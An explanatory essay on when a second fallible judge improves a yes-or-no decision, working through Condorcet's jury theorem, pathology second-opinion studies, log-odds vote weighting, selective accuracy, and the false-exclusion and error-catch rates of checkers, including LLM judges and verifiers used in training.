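# When a second fallible judge improves a binary decision

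## Two judges and one yes-or-no question

Doctors ask for a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis, editors on a manuscript, and engineers on a program's output. Most people who ask for one expect two judges to make fewer mistakes than one. That is sometimes true, and probability theory can help determine when. The mathematics goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how reliable a majority vote is if every voter is sometimes wrong.

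A woman has a lump in her breast. A surgeon removes a sample of tissue, and a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease by examining tissue under a microscope, has to say whether it is cancer. The pathologist says yes. Before anyone operates, a second pathologist reads the same slide and says no. Both are competent, but they sometimes make mistakes. If the hospital gets a second reading of every slide, will its final decisions be correct more often than if it relied on the first reading alone?

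Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, simulated various rules for second opinions using 240 breast biopsies that 115 pathologists had read independently. Single readers misclassified 24.7 percent of cases. With a second opinion on every case, the rate fell to 18.1 percent. But the simulation added a third pathologist to decide whenever the first two disagreed, so the lower rate is for a panel of up to three readers and does not show the effect of adding only a second.

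Here, the first judge is the one whose verdict stands by default, and the second judge is consulted about that verdict. Neither has to be a person. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce its own, acts as a judge when it marks a response correct or incorrect in place of a human. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses this set-up. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes comparison as the other common form, in which the model sees several responses together and picks the best one.

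### Accuracy, chance and base rate

The facts determine the correct answer, regardless of who votes or how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this as the central commitment of the subject. Researchers who measure accuracy usually need a stand-in for the facts. In the breast study, it was the consensus of three experienced pathologists, so a participant who was right but disagreed with that consensus counted as wrong.

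A judge's accuracy is the share of cases the judge answers correctly. The first judge's accuracy is p and the second's is q. A pathologist with p = 0.8 is right on 80 slides in 100. Chance accuracy on a yes-or-no question is 0.5, because a coin toss gets half the cases right however many of them are cancer.

The base rate is how often each answer is correct, before taking any judge's opinion into account. If 10 samples in 100 are cancer, someone who writes "no cancer" on every form is right 90 times but misses every cancer. A pathologist with an accuracy of 0.8 is right much more often than a coin flip, but less often than someone who always writes "no cancer".

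A judge's accuracy depends on the base rate if it is better at recognising one answer than the other. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that recognises 90 percent of correct responses and 70 percent of incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 0.80 when half the responses are correct, 0.88 when nine in ten are, and 0.72 when only one in ten is. The pathologists' overall error rate of 24.7 percent also depends on the mix of cases. They misclassified 52.2 percent of the slides with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and 3.9 percent of those with invasive cancer, and the researchers deliberately included more difficult cases than a clinic would see. If three-quarters of the slides had been plainly benign and one in twenty had shown atypia, with the rest split evenly between invasive cancer and the early form known as DCIS, the same error rates for each category would average about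 14 percent. An accuracy figure from one set of cases is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a set with a different mix.

### Independent errors

Two judges are conditionally independent if, once you know the correct answer, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help you predict the other's. Suppose 100 samples all contain cancer and each of two pathologists recognises 80 percent of cancers. The first misses 20. If the two are conditionally independent, the second misses a fifth of those 20, so both miss the same 4 cancers. If they trained in the same department and have trouble with the same odd-looking cells, both might miss 15 of the 20, or all of them.

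The word "conditionally" is needed because good judges often agree simply by responding to the same truth. Suppose half of all samples are cancer, and each pathologist is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the sample is cancer. Even if their errors are unrelated, the second says yes to 50 percent of samples overall but to 68 percent of those to which the first said yes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

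The most obvious way for a second judge to lose independence is to be influenced by the first. UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* describes an experiment in which 149 pathologists read skin biopsies and then, more than a year later, unknowingly read slides from the same patients again. For a random selection of the cases, the researchers also showed them another pathologist's diagnosis, which was always more severe or less severe than their own first diagnosis. The pathologists' second diagnoses shifted towards the one they were shown, sometimes away from a diagnosis they had previously got right. This happened even to those who had said in a survey that first diagnoses did not influence them at all. Joann Elmore, who led the experiment, advises hiding the first opinion from anyone whose independent view is wanted.

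Hiding the first judge's answer from the second removes only part of the correlation between their errors. Two pathologists who never communicate still look at the same slide, and if the tissue is misleading, it misleads both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer statistical independence from the absence of contact. Shared evidence, training and working conditions all push errors in the same direction.

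### Three things a second judge might improve

Suppose the same two pathologists are each right 80 percent of the time on either kind of sample, their judgments are conditionally independent, and half the samples are cancer. In 100 cases, on average, both are right 64 times and both are wrong 4 times. They disagree in the other 32, and each is right in 16 of those.

In a forced choice, someone must give one of the two answers in every case, and success is the share of all cases answered correctly. For this pair, that share is 80 percent with or without the second judge, because a disagreement between equally accurate judges gives no reason to switch answers.

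A second reading changes how confident the patient can be in a particular verdict, even though it doesn't improve the hospital's overall accuracy when it must choose yes or no. Before the second reading, any verdict of the first pathologist has an 80 percent chance of being correct. If the second pathologist agrees, the chance rises to 64 in 68, or about 94 percent. If the second disagrees, it drops to 50 percent. The difference may matter a good deal to the patient, for instance in deciding whether to have another biopsy.

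The hospital may also withhold a decision, meaning that it leaves the case open, tries it again or passes it to someone else because a judge objected. If it withholds all 32 disagreements, it issues 68 diagnoses, of which 64 are correct. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the standard terms for this. Coverage is the share of cases that receive an answer, here 0.68, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, here 0.94. They also give the upper limit, which is set by a perfect detector of the first judge's errors. It would withhold exactly the 20 wrong verdicts and reach a selective accuracy of 1 at a coverage of 0.8. Disagreement is a much cruder detector, since the first judge was right in 16 of the 32 cases it withholds.

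So a supplier could truthfully report that a second judge had raised accuracy from 80 to 94 percent, while a customer who needed an answer in every case would still get 80 percent. Whether withholding an answer is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 32 open cases and what they cost, and the 94 percent figure doesn't measure either.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one language model answer questions and then computed how improbable each answer was according to a second model. In one pairing on a broad multiple-choice exam, the first model got 56 percent of the questions right and the second 72 percent. Given a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right answer from the first model, the second model rated the wrong one as less probable about 90 percent of the time. The first model's own uncertainty distinguished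 them 50 percent of the time, which is chance. Averaged over all pairings on that exam, the figures were 73 and 59 percent. A user can withhold the answers the second model rates as improbable, which raises selective accuracy, or send those questions to the second model and use its answers instead. The second approach still answers every question, so the relevant measure is forced-choice accuracy over all questions.

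Some often-quoted results about second opinions measure none of these. Mayo Clinic reported that only 12 percent of patients who came for a second opinion had their original diagnosis confirmed as complete and correct, while as many as 88 percent went home with a new or refined one. These figures measure how often the diagnosis changed. Hardeep Singh, a patient safety researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, said in MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* (2015) that researchers do not know how the cases behind such numbers turned out, and so cannot tell which doctor was right. Agreement does not show who was right either, because two readings can match and both be wrong. In the breast study, two separate readings of the same slide matched 70.4 percent of the time when each came from one pathologist and 79.3 percent when each included second opinions.

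A forced-choice figure can also obscure which kind of error fell. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, ran a similar simulation on 240 skin lesions, many of them hard to classify. Second opinions on every case reduced misclassification from 47.9 to 44.8 percent. Diagnoses that were too severe fell from 6.3 to 3.1 percent, but diagnoses that were too mild, which include missed melanomas, stayed at just under 42 percent.

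### Ruling an answer out

Often the second judge says only that the first answer is wrong. This verdict is an exclusion, which rules out an answer without necessarily saying which one is right. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning from Complementary Labels* that with two classes, ruling out one selects the other, so "not class 1" means class 2. With more than two classes, it means only that the answer is one of the others.

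The second situation is common in medicine. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who is sure that an illness has nothing to do with the heart but has no idea what it is. With four possible answers, someone who can rule out one but knows nothing else still has a two-in-three chance of guessing wrong.

Yin and colleagues work out how much weaker this kind of information is when the task is to grade an AI system. Suppose each question has K options and an expert rules out one wrong option, picked at random. A system that answers wrongly lands on that particular option only once in K − 1 times. With four options, a system that is wrong on 30 percent of questions hits the excluded option on 10 percent and avoids it on 90, so a naive count would flatter it badly. The corrected estimate is

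accuracy = (K − 1) × (share of exclusions avoided) − (K − 2),

which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, as it should. The price is more data. To match the precision of ordinary labels, one needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions, where A is the system's true accuracy. That is nearly four times as many in this example. Put K = 2 and the factor is exactly 1, in line with Ishida and colleagues' remark that nothing is lost with two classes.

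All of this assumes the exclusions are correct. A fallible second judge will sometimes exclude the right answer, and on a yes-or-no question that leaves only the wrong one. On the other hand, disagreement is easier to interpret when there are only two answers, because exactly one of the two judges must be right. Singh also raised the possibility that both diagnoses are wrong, which can happen only because there are more than two to choose from. The breast study sorted slides into four categories, and in 5.1 percent of its simulated panels all three pathologists gave different answers.

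### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known result about combining fallible judges, concerns majority votes on questions with two answers. It assumes that all voters have the same accuracy, above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows from one odd number to the next, and it approaches 1 as the group becomes very large.

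Suppose three independent judges each have an accuracy of 0.8. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right with probability 0.896. The majority is more accurate than a single judge because it is still right when one of the three is wrong. The improvement is small when the judges are barely better than a coin. Three judges with an accuracy of 0.52 have a majority accuracy of only 0.53. If each judge's accuracy is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. With three judges at 0.4, it is right with probability 0.35.

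The pathologists' results can be compared with this arithmetic, because a second opinion with a third reader for disagreements gives the same result as a majority vote of three. Single readers of breast slides were right 75.3 percent of the time. Three independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 85 percent of the time, and the simulated panels reached 81.9 percent. For skin lesions, single readers were right 52.1 percent of the time. The arithmetic predicts 53.1 percent for three, and the panels did slightly better, at 55.2 percent. The comparison is loose in both cases, since the studies used four and five categories and some kinds of slide were far harder than others. The theorem also assumes that readers err independently, and errors they all share would lower a panel's accuracy.

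The theorem does not cover two judges. It compares one voter with three, and three with five, because an odd group always produces a majority. If two judges agree, the decision is the same as the first judge's alone, and if they disagree, there is no majority to follow.

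## Can the second opinion change the decision?

*Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Royalty, 2025) describes a guessing game with two judges, neither of whom can outvote the other. Bob flips a coin and shows it to Alice. Alice reports heads or tails, but she lies 20 percent of the time, and the player guesses how the coin landed. A player who trusts Alice wins 80 percent of the time. Bob then makes a report too. He also lies 20 percent of the time, independently of Alice.

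Bob's report doesn't make the player's guesses more accurate. Royalty simulated a million flips and got 80 percent again. As with the two equally accurate pathologists, the second report changes how sure the player should be but never gives a reason to change the guess. A third friend who lies just as often would help by breaking ties, but a fourth would bring ties back and wouldn't improve accuracy further.

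### A weaker second judge

Alice and Bob are equally reliable, so the player learns nothing about the coin when they disagree. Suppose instead that the first judge has an accuracy of 0.8 and the second 0.7. Their errors are conditionally independent, each judge recognises both answers equally well, and yes and no are equally common. On average, 100 cases divide like this:

| | Second judge right | Second judge wrong |
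|---|---|---|
| First judge right | 56 | 24 |
| First judge wrong | 14 | 6 |

The judges agree in 62 cases and are right in 56 of them, or 90.3 percent. They disagree in 38, and the first judge is right in 24 of those, or 63.2 percent. The best policy in a disagreement is therefore to keep the first judge's answer, which gives 56 + 24 = 80 correct answers, the same number as the first judge gives alone. Treating the judges as equals and tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 75 on average, which is worse than not asking for a second opinion.

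Under these assumptions, adding a more accurate second judge doesn't make the pair more accurate than its better member either. If the second judge's accuracy is 0.9, the best policy is to follow the second judge in every disagreement. The pair then gets 90 out of 100 answers right, the same as the second judge alone, because the first judge no longer influences the decision.

The second opinion still carries information about the first judge's mistakes. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, the 38 disagreements per 100 cases contain 14 of the first judge's 20 errors, and correcting only those 14 would raise accuracy to 94 percent. But they are mixed in with 24 cases that the first judge got right. More accurate judges disagree less often. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) gives the expected share of disagreements for two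 independent judges of equal accuracy a as 2a(1 − a), which is 32 percent at 0.8 and 18 percent at 0.9. To gain anything from the disagreements, one needs some further clue about which judge is right in each case.

### How much each vote should count

The same result follows from a general rule for weighing independent votes. It is easiest to derive with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, the odds of yes are 1.

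A judge with accuracy p says yes with probability p when yes is correct, and with probability 1 − p when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a yes from this judge multiplies the odds that yes is correct by p/(1 − p), and a no divides them by the same factor. The factor is 4 for an accuracy of 0.8 and 7/3 for 0.7. If the odds start even, and the first judge (accuracy 0.8) says yes and the second (accuracy 0.7) says no, the odds become 4 ÷ (7/3) = 12/7. This is a probability of 12/19, or 63.2 percent, which matches the count in the table.

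Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each judge gets a log-odds weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which counts as positive for a yes and negative for a no:

total = ln(base rate of yes / base rate of no) + sum of the signed weights

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best answer is yes when the total is above zero and no when it is below.

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) both present this as the rule that makes a group of independent judges as accurate as possible. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. Any set of votes leaves two possibilities. If the first judge says yes and the second says no, either the first is right and the second wrong, or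 the reverse. A decision rule is most accurate if it picks the more probable of the two. The ratio of their probabilities equals e raised to the weighted sum of the votes, so the sign of the sum shows which is more probable.

The proof also shows that, when the base rate is even, the best possible accuracy is the sum of the larger probabilities from each pair of opposite stories. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, "both right" has probability 0.56 and "both wrong" has 0.06, while "only the first right" has 0.24 and "only the second right" has 0.14. The best accuracy for any rule that uses only these two votes is therefore 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80.

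| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weight | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

(Shapley and Grofman print smaller weights because they used base-10 logarithms, although they label them natural ones. The choice of base makes no difference to any decision.)

The same gain in accuracy adds more weight when a judge is already accurate. Raising accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60 adds about 0.2 to a judge's weight, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds more than 0.7. A judge's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but whether their vote can change the decision also depends on who else is voting. Shapley and Grofman illustrate this with three judges whose accuracies are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The two weaker judges together weigh 0.61, less than the best judge's 0.85, so the best judge should decide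 alone. An equal vote among the three would be right only 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best judge. If the weakest judge improves to 0.65, the other two judges together weigh 1.02 and can outvote the best one. Simple majority is then the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9 percent.

### Testing whether a verdict can change the action

Before asking for a second opinion, one can add up the evidence so far and see how far the total is from zero, the line between the two answers. The second judge can move the total by at most that judge's weight. If neither a yes nor a no would move the total past zero, the second opinion can't change the decision and so can't improve it.

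With an even base rate, the first judge's verdict puts the total ln(p/(1 − p)) away from the line. The second judge can move it across only with a larger weight, which means q must be greater than p. If q equals p, as with Alice and Bob, a disagreement leaves the total exactly on the line. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the line is no longer at zero, but the test works the same way.

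Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers decision makers who lean towards one answer at the start or have more to lose from one kind of error. The best procedure depends on these factors and on the judges' abilities. It may be a simple majority, a weighted or qualified majority, or what they call the expert rule, under which one judge decides alone. The expert rule always applies when there are two judges with fixed accuracies, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of error are equally serious.

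The test also explains why a second opinion seems obviously useful in other settings. Royalty suggests that the coin result feels surprising because people usually meet such problems in betting, where they can stake more when both friends agree. Suppose a correct bet wins 1 dollar, a wrong bet loses 5, and the player may decline to bet. Alice alone isn't reliable enough to bet on, because over 100 flips the player would win 80 dollars and lose 100. If the player bets only when Alice and Bob agree, he wins 64 dollars and loses 20. Bob's report is worth 44 dollars per 100 flips here because it can change whether the player bets, but it was worth nothing when the player had to name heads or tails every time.

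### When one answer is more common

When positive and negative cases are not equally common, the prior log-odds are not zero, and a second judge no more accurate than the first can improve a forced choice. Suppose that 10 percent of cases are positive, and that two independent judges each correctly identify 90 percent of positive cases (a sensitivity of 0.9) and 90 percent of negative cases (a specificity of 0.9).

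Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are positive and 900 are negative. One judge working alone finds 90 of the positives but also raises 90 false alarms, so a yes is right only half the time. Overall, the judge is right in 900 cases, no more than someone who always answers no. Now suppose the answer is yes only if both judges say yes. Both recognise 81 of the positives, and both raise a false alarm on 9 of the negatives. The answer is then correct in 81 + 891 = 972 cases, or 97.2 percent.

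In log-odds, the case starts at −2.20 and each judge has a weight of 2.20. A yes from the first judge brings the total to zero, so the second judge's answer decides the case. A no brings the total to −4.39, and even a yes from the second judge leaves it below zero. The second judge therefore needs to see only the 180 cases to which the first said yes, and accuracy is still 97.2 percent.

The gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms, which fall from 90 to 9. Missed positives rise from 10 to 19, so the rule is worse than one judge for anyone who considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

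For two equally accurate judges, the result in the coin game holds only when exactly half the cases are positive. If the share of positive cases, r, is below one half, requiring both judges to say yes raises accuracy above the first judge's by p(1 − p)(1 − 2r), where p is the accuracy of each judge. With p = 0.8, the gain is zero when half the cases are positive and 3.2 percentage points when 40 percent are.

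A weaker second judge needs a larger imbalance between positive and negative cases to change the best decision. With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, the second judge can change it when between about 10 and 37 percent of cases are positive or, by symmetry, between 63 and 90 percent. If 20 percent are positive, answering yes only when both judges do is 86.4 percent accurate, while following the first judge alone or always answering no is 80 percent accurate. Outside those ranges, either the second judge can't outweigh the first, or the rarer answer is so improbable that even two judges agreeing on it don't justify giving it. Shapley and Grofman describe the same effect in voting: if one option is more likely to be correct from the start, the group should require a special majority to choose the other, while each voter's weight stays the same.

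A second judge who is much more reliable on one answer than the other can help even when the base rate is 50 percent. Suppose that half of 1,000 samples are cancer and that the first pathologist is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds. The second recognises only half of all cancers but wrongly reports cancer in just 1 healthy sample in 100. The second pathologist's overall accuracy is 74.5 percent, lower than the first's, but a yes from the second multiplies the odds of cancer by 50, which is enough to reverse the first's no. Reversing the decision in those cases catches 50 of the 100 cancers the first missed and adds 4 false alarms, so accuracy rises from 80 to 84.6 percent. The requirement that q exceed p therefore applies only to a second judge whose yes and no are equally trustworthy.

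### When confidence varies from case to case

An accuracy of 0.8 is an average, and few judges are equally reliable on every case. Suppose the first judge feels sure about half the cases and gets 95 percent of them right, but feels unsure about the other half and gets only 65 percent right. The second judge has a 75 percent chance of being right on any case and doesn't indicate how confident they are. Yes and no are again equally common.

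The log-odds test applies to each case separately, so a second judge who looks useless on average, with an accuracy of 0.75 against the first judge's 0.80, can still improve the decisions. When the first judge is sure, that verdict has a weight of 2.94, and the second judge's 1.10 is too small to overturn it. When the first judge is unsure, the weight is only 0.62, and the second judge should prevail. The pair is then right in 95 percent of the half where the first judge is sure and 75 percent of the other half, or 85 percent overall, which is better than either judge alone.

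Two equally accurate judges can be more accurate together than alone if both can say how sure they are. Suppose each is sure in half the cases, and is right 95 percent of the time when sure and 65 percent when unsure, or 80 percent overall. If one judge's doubts are unrelated to the other's, at least one is sure in three-quarters of the cases, and following that judge gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. In the remaining quarter, both are unsure and the pair is right 65 percent of the time. Together they are right in 87.5 percent of all cases.

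These gains depend on the first judge being more accurate when sure than when unsure. If the first judge were right 80 percent of the time in both cases, deferring when unsure to the second judge, who is right 75 percent of the time, would lower overall accuracy to 77.5 percent.

### Pairs who talk to each other

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested whether people can communicate their confidence well enough to benefit. Two participants watched two very brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each participant privately chose which display contained that patch. They then compared their choices and, if they disagreed, talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers plotted each person's choices against the real difference in contrast. A steeper slope means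 the person could reliably detect smaller differences.

In an experiment with 15 pairs of similar ability, the slope for the joint decisions was steeper than that of the better partner. Two variations suggest why. In the first, 14 other pairs learned each other's choices but couldn't discuss them, and when they disagreed, the computer picked one partner at random to decide. These pairs did no better than their better member, although they learned the correct answer after every trial and could have worked out who was more reliable. In the second, another 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, and they beat their better member. Knowing a partner's choice was not enough, as the arithmetic for two votes would predict. The researchers think conversation helped because partners could share how confident each was on that particular trial.

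In another experiment with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to some of the displays. The pairs still gained when both partners had the same amount of noise, or none, but not when only one partner's display was noisy. Bahrami and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which partners share only their confidence. If the partners' slopes are s₁ and s₂, the model gives a joint slope of (s₁ + s₂)/√2, so two equal partners should reach 1.41 times their individual slope. But if the weaker partner's slope is less than √2 − 1, or about 41 percent, of the stronger partner's, the joint slope falls below the stronger partner's own.

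The results followed this prediction fairly closely. A straight line fitted to them crosses the break-even point at a ratio of about 0.43. The evidence that badly matched pairs do worse than their better partner is weaker than the evidence that they do no better. Most results with a ratio under 0.4 fell below the better partner's level, but averaged over all trials with unequal noise, the pairs did about as well as the better partner.

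Listening to a weaker partner would never do harm if people gave that partner's opinion its proper weight. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, a later discussion of these experiments, suggests that people combine what they saw and how reliable their eyesight is into one impression of confidence, which the listener can't separate into its two parts.

This can hurt accuracy. For example, the judge who is right 95 percent of the time when sure and 65 percent when unsure might have a weaker partner who is right 75 percent of the time when sure and 55 percent when unsure. Each is sure in half the cases, independently of the other. If the pair follows whoever says "sure", and picks one of the two at random when both or neither do, it is right 78.75 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the stronger judge alone. If the pair instead took into account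 how reliable each judge's "sure" is, it would follow the weaker partner only when that partner was sure and the stronger one was not, and it would be right 82.5 percent of the time.

Ralf Kurvers and colleagues found in 2016 that doctors, too, must be similarly accurate for their combined diagnosis to beat that of the best doctor in the group. Their study, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer that more than 140 doctors had already made. The researchers combined these without any discussion between the doctors, either by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis, which also works when two doctors disagree. When the doctors' accuracies were too far apart, the combined diagnosis was worse than the best doctor's. This held for groups of different sizes, and whether the best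 doctor was strong or weak. A hospital that wants to pair its readers therefore needs to know how accurate each one is, and Kurvers and colleagues suggest using accuracy as a criterion when choosing doctors for the double reading of mammograms.

### Confident and wrong

Koriat's *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) showed that the gain doesn't require conversation. Thirty-eight people did the same visual task as in the 2010 experiments, but alone, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50 to 100 percent. Koriat then matched people of similar accuracy into 19 pairs whose members never met, and for each trial he took the more confident member's answer. He had first put everyone's ratings on a common scale so that habitually confident people wouldn't dominate, but the raw ratings gave the same pattern.

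The more confident answer was right 69.88 percent of the time, compared with 67.82 percent for the better member of each pair and 66.98 percent for the weaker one. The improvement was only about two percentage points, but it appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs. Koriat found a similar benefit with general-knowledge questions about the size and population of European countries.

He then had participants judge which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area, deliberately including many items that most people would get wrong. On items that most people got right, choosing the more confident answer again helped. It was right 85.87 percent of the time, against 82.48 percent for the better member. On items that most people got wrong, it was right only 19.87 percent of the time, against 26.60 percent for the better member. Choosing the *less* confident answer on those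 items would have been right 31.89 percent of the time.

Koriat's explanation is that people feel confident when most of the considerations that come to mind point the same way. Because people draw on much the same considerations, they tend to be more confident in answers that others would also give, and confidence is a sign of accuracy only when the popular answer is correct. When two people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. A judge who is right less than half the time on such questions has a negative log-odds weight, and the more confident the judge is, the stronger the evidence that the answer is wrong. Knowing this helps little unless one can tell in advance which questions are misleading.

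The confidence rule can still help on a mixture of ordinary and misleading items. With Koriat's figures for lines and shapes, it gains 3.39 points on ordinary items and loses 6.73 on misleading ones, so it gives a net gain as long as misleading items make up less than about a third of the total. That break-even point will differ between tasks, and someone who seeks a second opinion only on hard cases may well be selecting the misleading ones.

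The members of Koriat's virtual pairs never talked, so they could not correct each other's mistakes. He expected conversation to make little difference because he assumed that the more confident person usually dominates a discussion. He calls this the amplification hypothesis in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015). *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, which reviews this research, reports that pairs who talk still rely on confidence even when it misleads them. It also describes a finding by Fusaroli and colleagues that partners gradually adopt the same words for how sure they are, and that pairs whose language converged more gained more accuracy.

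Asking the same person twice gives a weaker version of the same effect. When Koriat's participants repeated the task a week later, taking the more confident of their two answers raised accuracy on ordinary items by 1.3 points, less than half the gain from pairing two people. A person's two sets of answers correlated at 0.63, while those of two different people correlated at 0.02. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* extends the comparison to experts who diagnosed the same cases again months later. When an expert's two diagnoses conflicted, choosing the more confident one helped on cases that most experts got right and hurt on cases that most got wrong.

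Confidence may also be merely uninformative. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024) reports on two sets of data from general practitioners. More confident doctors were more often right when diagnosing written cases, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy when they diagnosed actors playing patients. With the actors, two equally accurate doctors who settled disagreements by following the more confident one would do no better than by tossing a coin. A clinic can check for this by recording how sure each doctor is before the correct diagnosis is known, and later comparing accuracy on the "sure" cases with accuracy on the rest.

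## When excluding an answer helps and when it hurts

A second judge may only check the first judge's answer, without giving one of their own. Such a checker can rule out a correct answer or let a wrong one stand, so it takes two numbers to describe their accuracy. The false exclusion rate, α, is the share of the first judge's correct answers that the checker rules out. The error catch rate, β, is the share of the first judge's wrong answers that the checker rules out. A perfect checker has α = 0 and β = 1, and one who approves everything has α = β = 0.

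α and β also describe a second judge who gives a full yes or no, because each disagreement rules out the first judge's answer. If the second judge's accuracy is q on both answers and the judges' errors are conditionally independent, β is q and α is 1 − q. The rates are different when the judges share mistakes, so measuring α and β on the first judge's actual answers is safest.

How good the checker has to be depends on what happens after it excludes an answer. A hospital can leave the case open or switch to the other diagnosis. If the first judge is right more than half the time, switching requires a better checker than leaving the case open does.

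### Withholding the excluded answers

Suppose the first judge answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, an accuracy of 0.8. A strict second judge rules out 240 of the right answers (α = 0.3) and 140 of the 200 wrong ones (β = 0.7). If the hospital withholds every answer the second judge ruled out, 620 answers remain, of which 560, or 90.3 percent, are correct.

In general,

accuracy of the surviving answers = p(1 − α) / (p(1 − α) + (1 − p)(1 − β))

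The formula is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are p/(1 − p). Surviving the check multiplies them by (1 − α)/(1 − β), the rate at which correct answers survive divided by the rate at which wrong ones do. Aksu (2026) calls this the verification odds law in *Odds Law*, where the formula looks different because α and β are acceptance rates. For the strict judge the factor is 0.7/0.3, which raises the odds from 4 to about 9.3.

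The factor is greater than 1 exactly when β is greater than α. This is the chance threshold, and it doesn't depend on p. When β equals α, the second judge does no better than excluding answers at random, so the remaining answers are no more accurate than the original set. When β is lower than α, the remaining answers are less accurate. For example, a judge with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 leaves 560 right answers and 180 wrong ones, an accuracy of 75.7 percent.

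A second judge can pass this test even when most of its verdicts are wrong. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.7, the judge correctly approves 320 of 1,000 answers and correctly excludes 140, so only 460 of its verdicts are correct. Yet 320 of the 380 answers it approves are right, or 84.2 percent, compared with 80 percent before the check.

A checker who approves all 1,000 answers gives 800 correct verdicts but does not improve accuracy. The strict judge gives only 700 correct verdicts, but the accepted answers are 10 points more accurate than the original set. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) therefore consider a checker's accuracy an incomplete guide to its usefulness. They instead measure "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus that of the original ones, which is positive exactly when β exceeds α.

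A high error catch rate isn't enough either, because a judge who excludes everything has a β of 1. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch of 222 programs, between 68 and 75, depending on the test condition, rejected every piece of work they checked. These programs produced more than 93 percent of the batch's false rejections. The benchmark scores them zero, the same as a program that approves everything. The batch's average α would be far too low for these programs and far too high for the rest, so each checker needs its own test. A handful of answers known to be correct is enough to identify a checker that rejects everything.

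The chance threshold also matters when a checker's verdicts are used to train a language model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common method in which a model writes several solutions to a problem, a checker passes or fails each one, and training makes the solutions with above-average scores more likely. If w is the share of the model's solutions that are wrong, their simplest equation is

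rate of change of w = −η × (β − α)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's scores. Everything except β − α is positive, so the sign of this difference determines whether wrong solutions become rarer or more common. (The difference is known in medical statistics as Youden's index.) As long as β exceeds α, a less reliable checker mainly slows the training down. If β is below α, training makes the model worse.

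Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the checker's scores while training a small model to write Python code. Accuracy on separate problems rose when β − α was positive and fell when it was negative. The two rates may change as the model's solutions change during training, so a checker that starts above the threshold could later fall below it.

### Switching to the other answer

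If the hospital switches to the other diagnosis whenever the second judge excludes an answer, it corrects some wrong answers but also replaces some right ones with wrong ones. With the strict judge, it gains 140 correct answers and loses 240. Accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, even though the answers that judge did not exclude are 90.3 percent accurate.

Accuracy after switching is

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

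This is greater than p when (1 − p)β is greater than pα, or when β/α exceeds the override threshold, p/(1 − p). With p = 0.8, the second judge must be more than four times as likely to rule out a wrong answer as a right one, but the strict judge's ratio is only 2.3.

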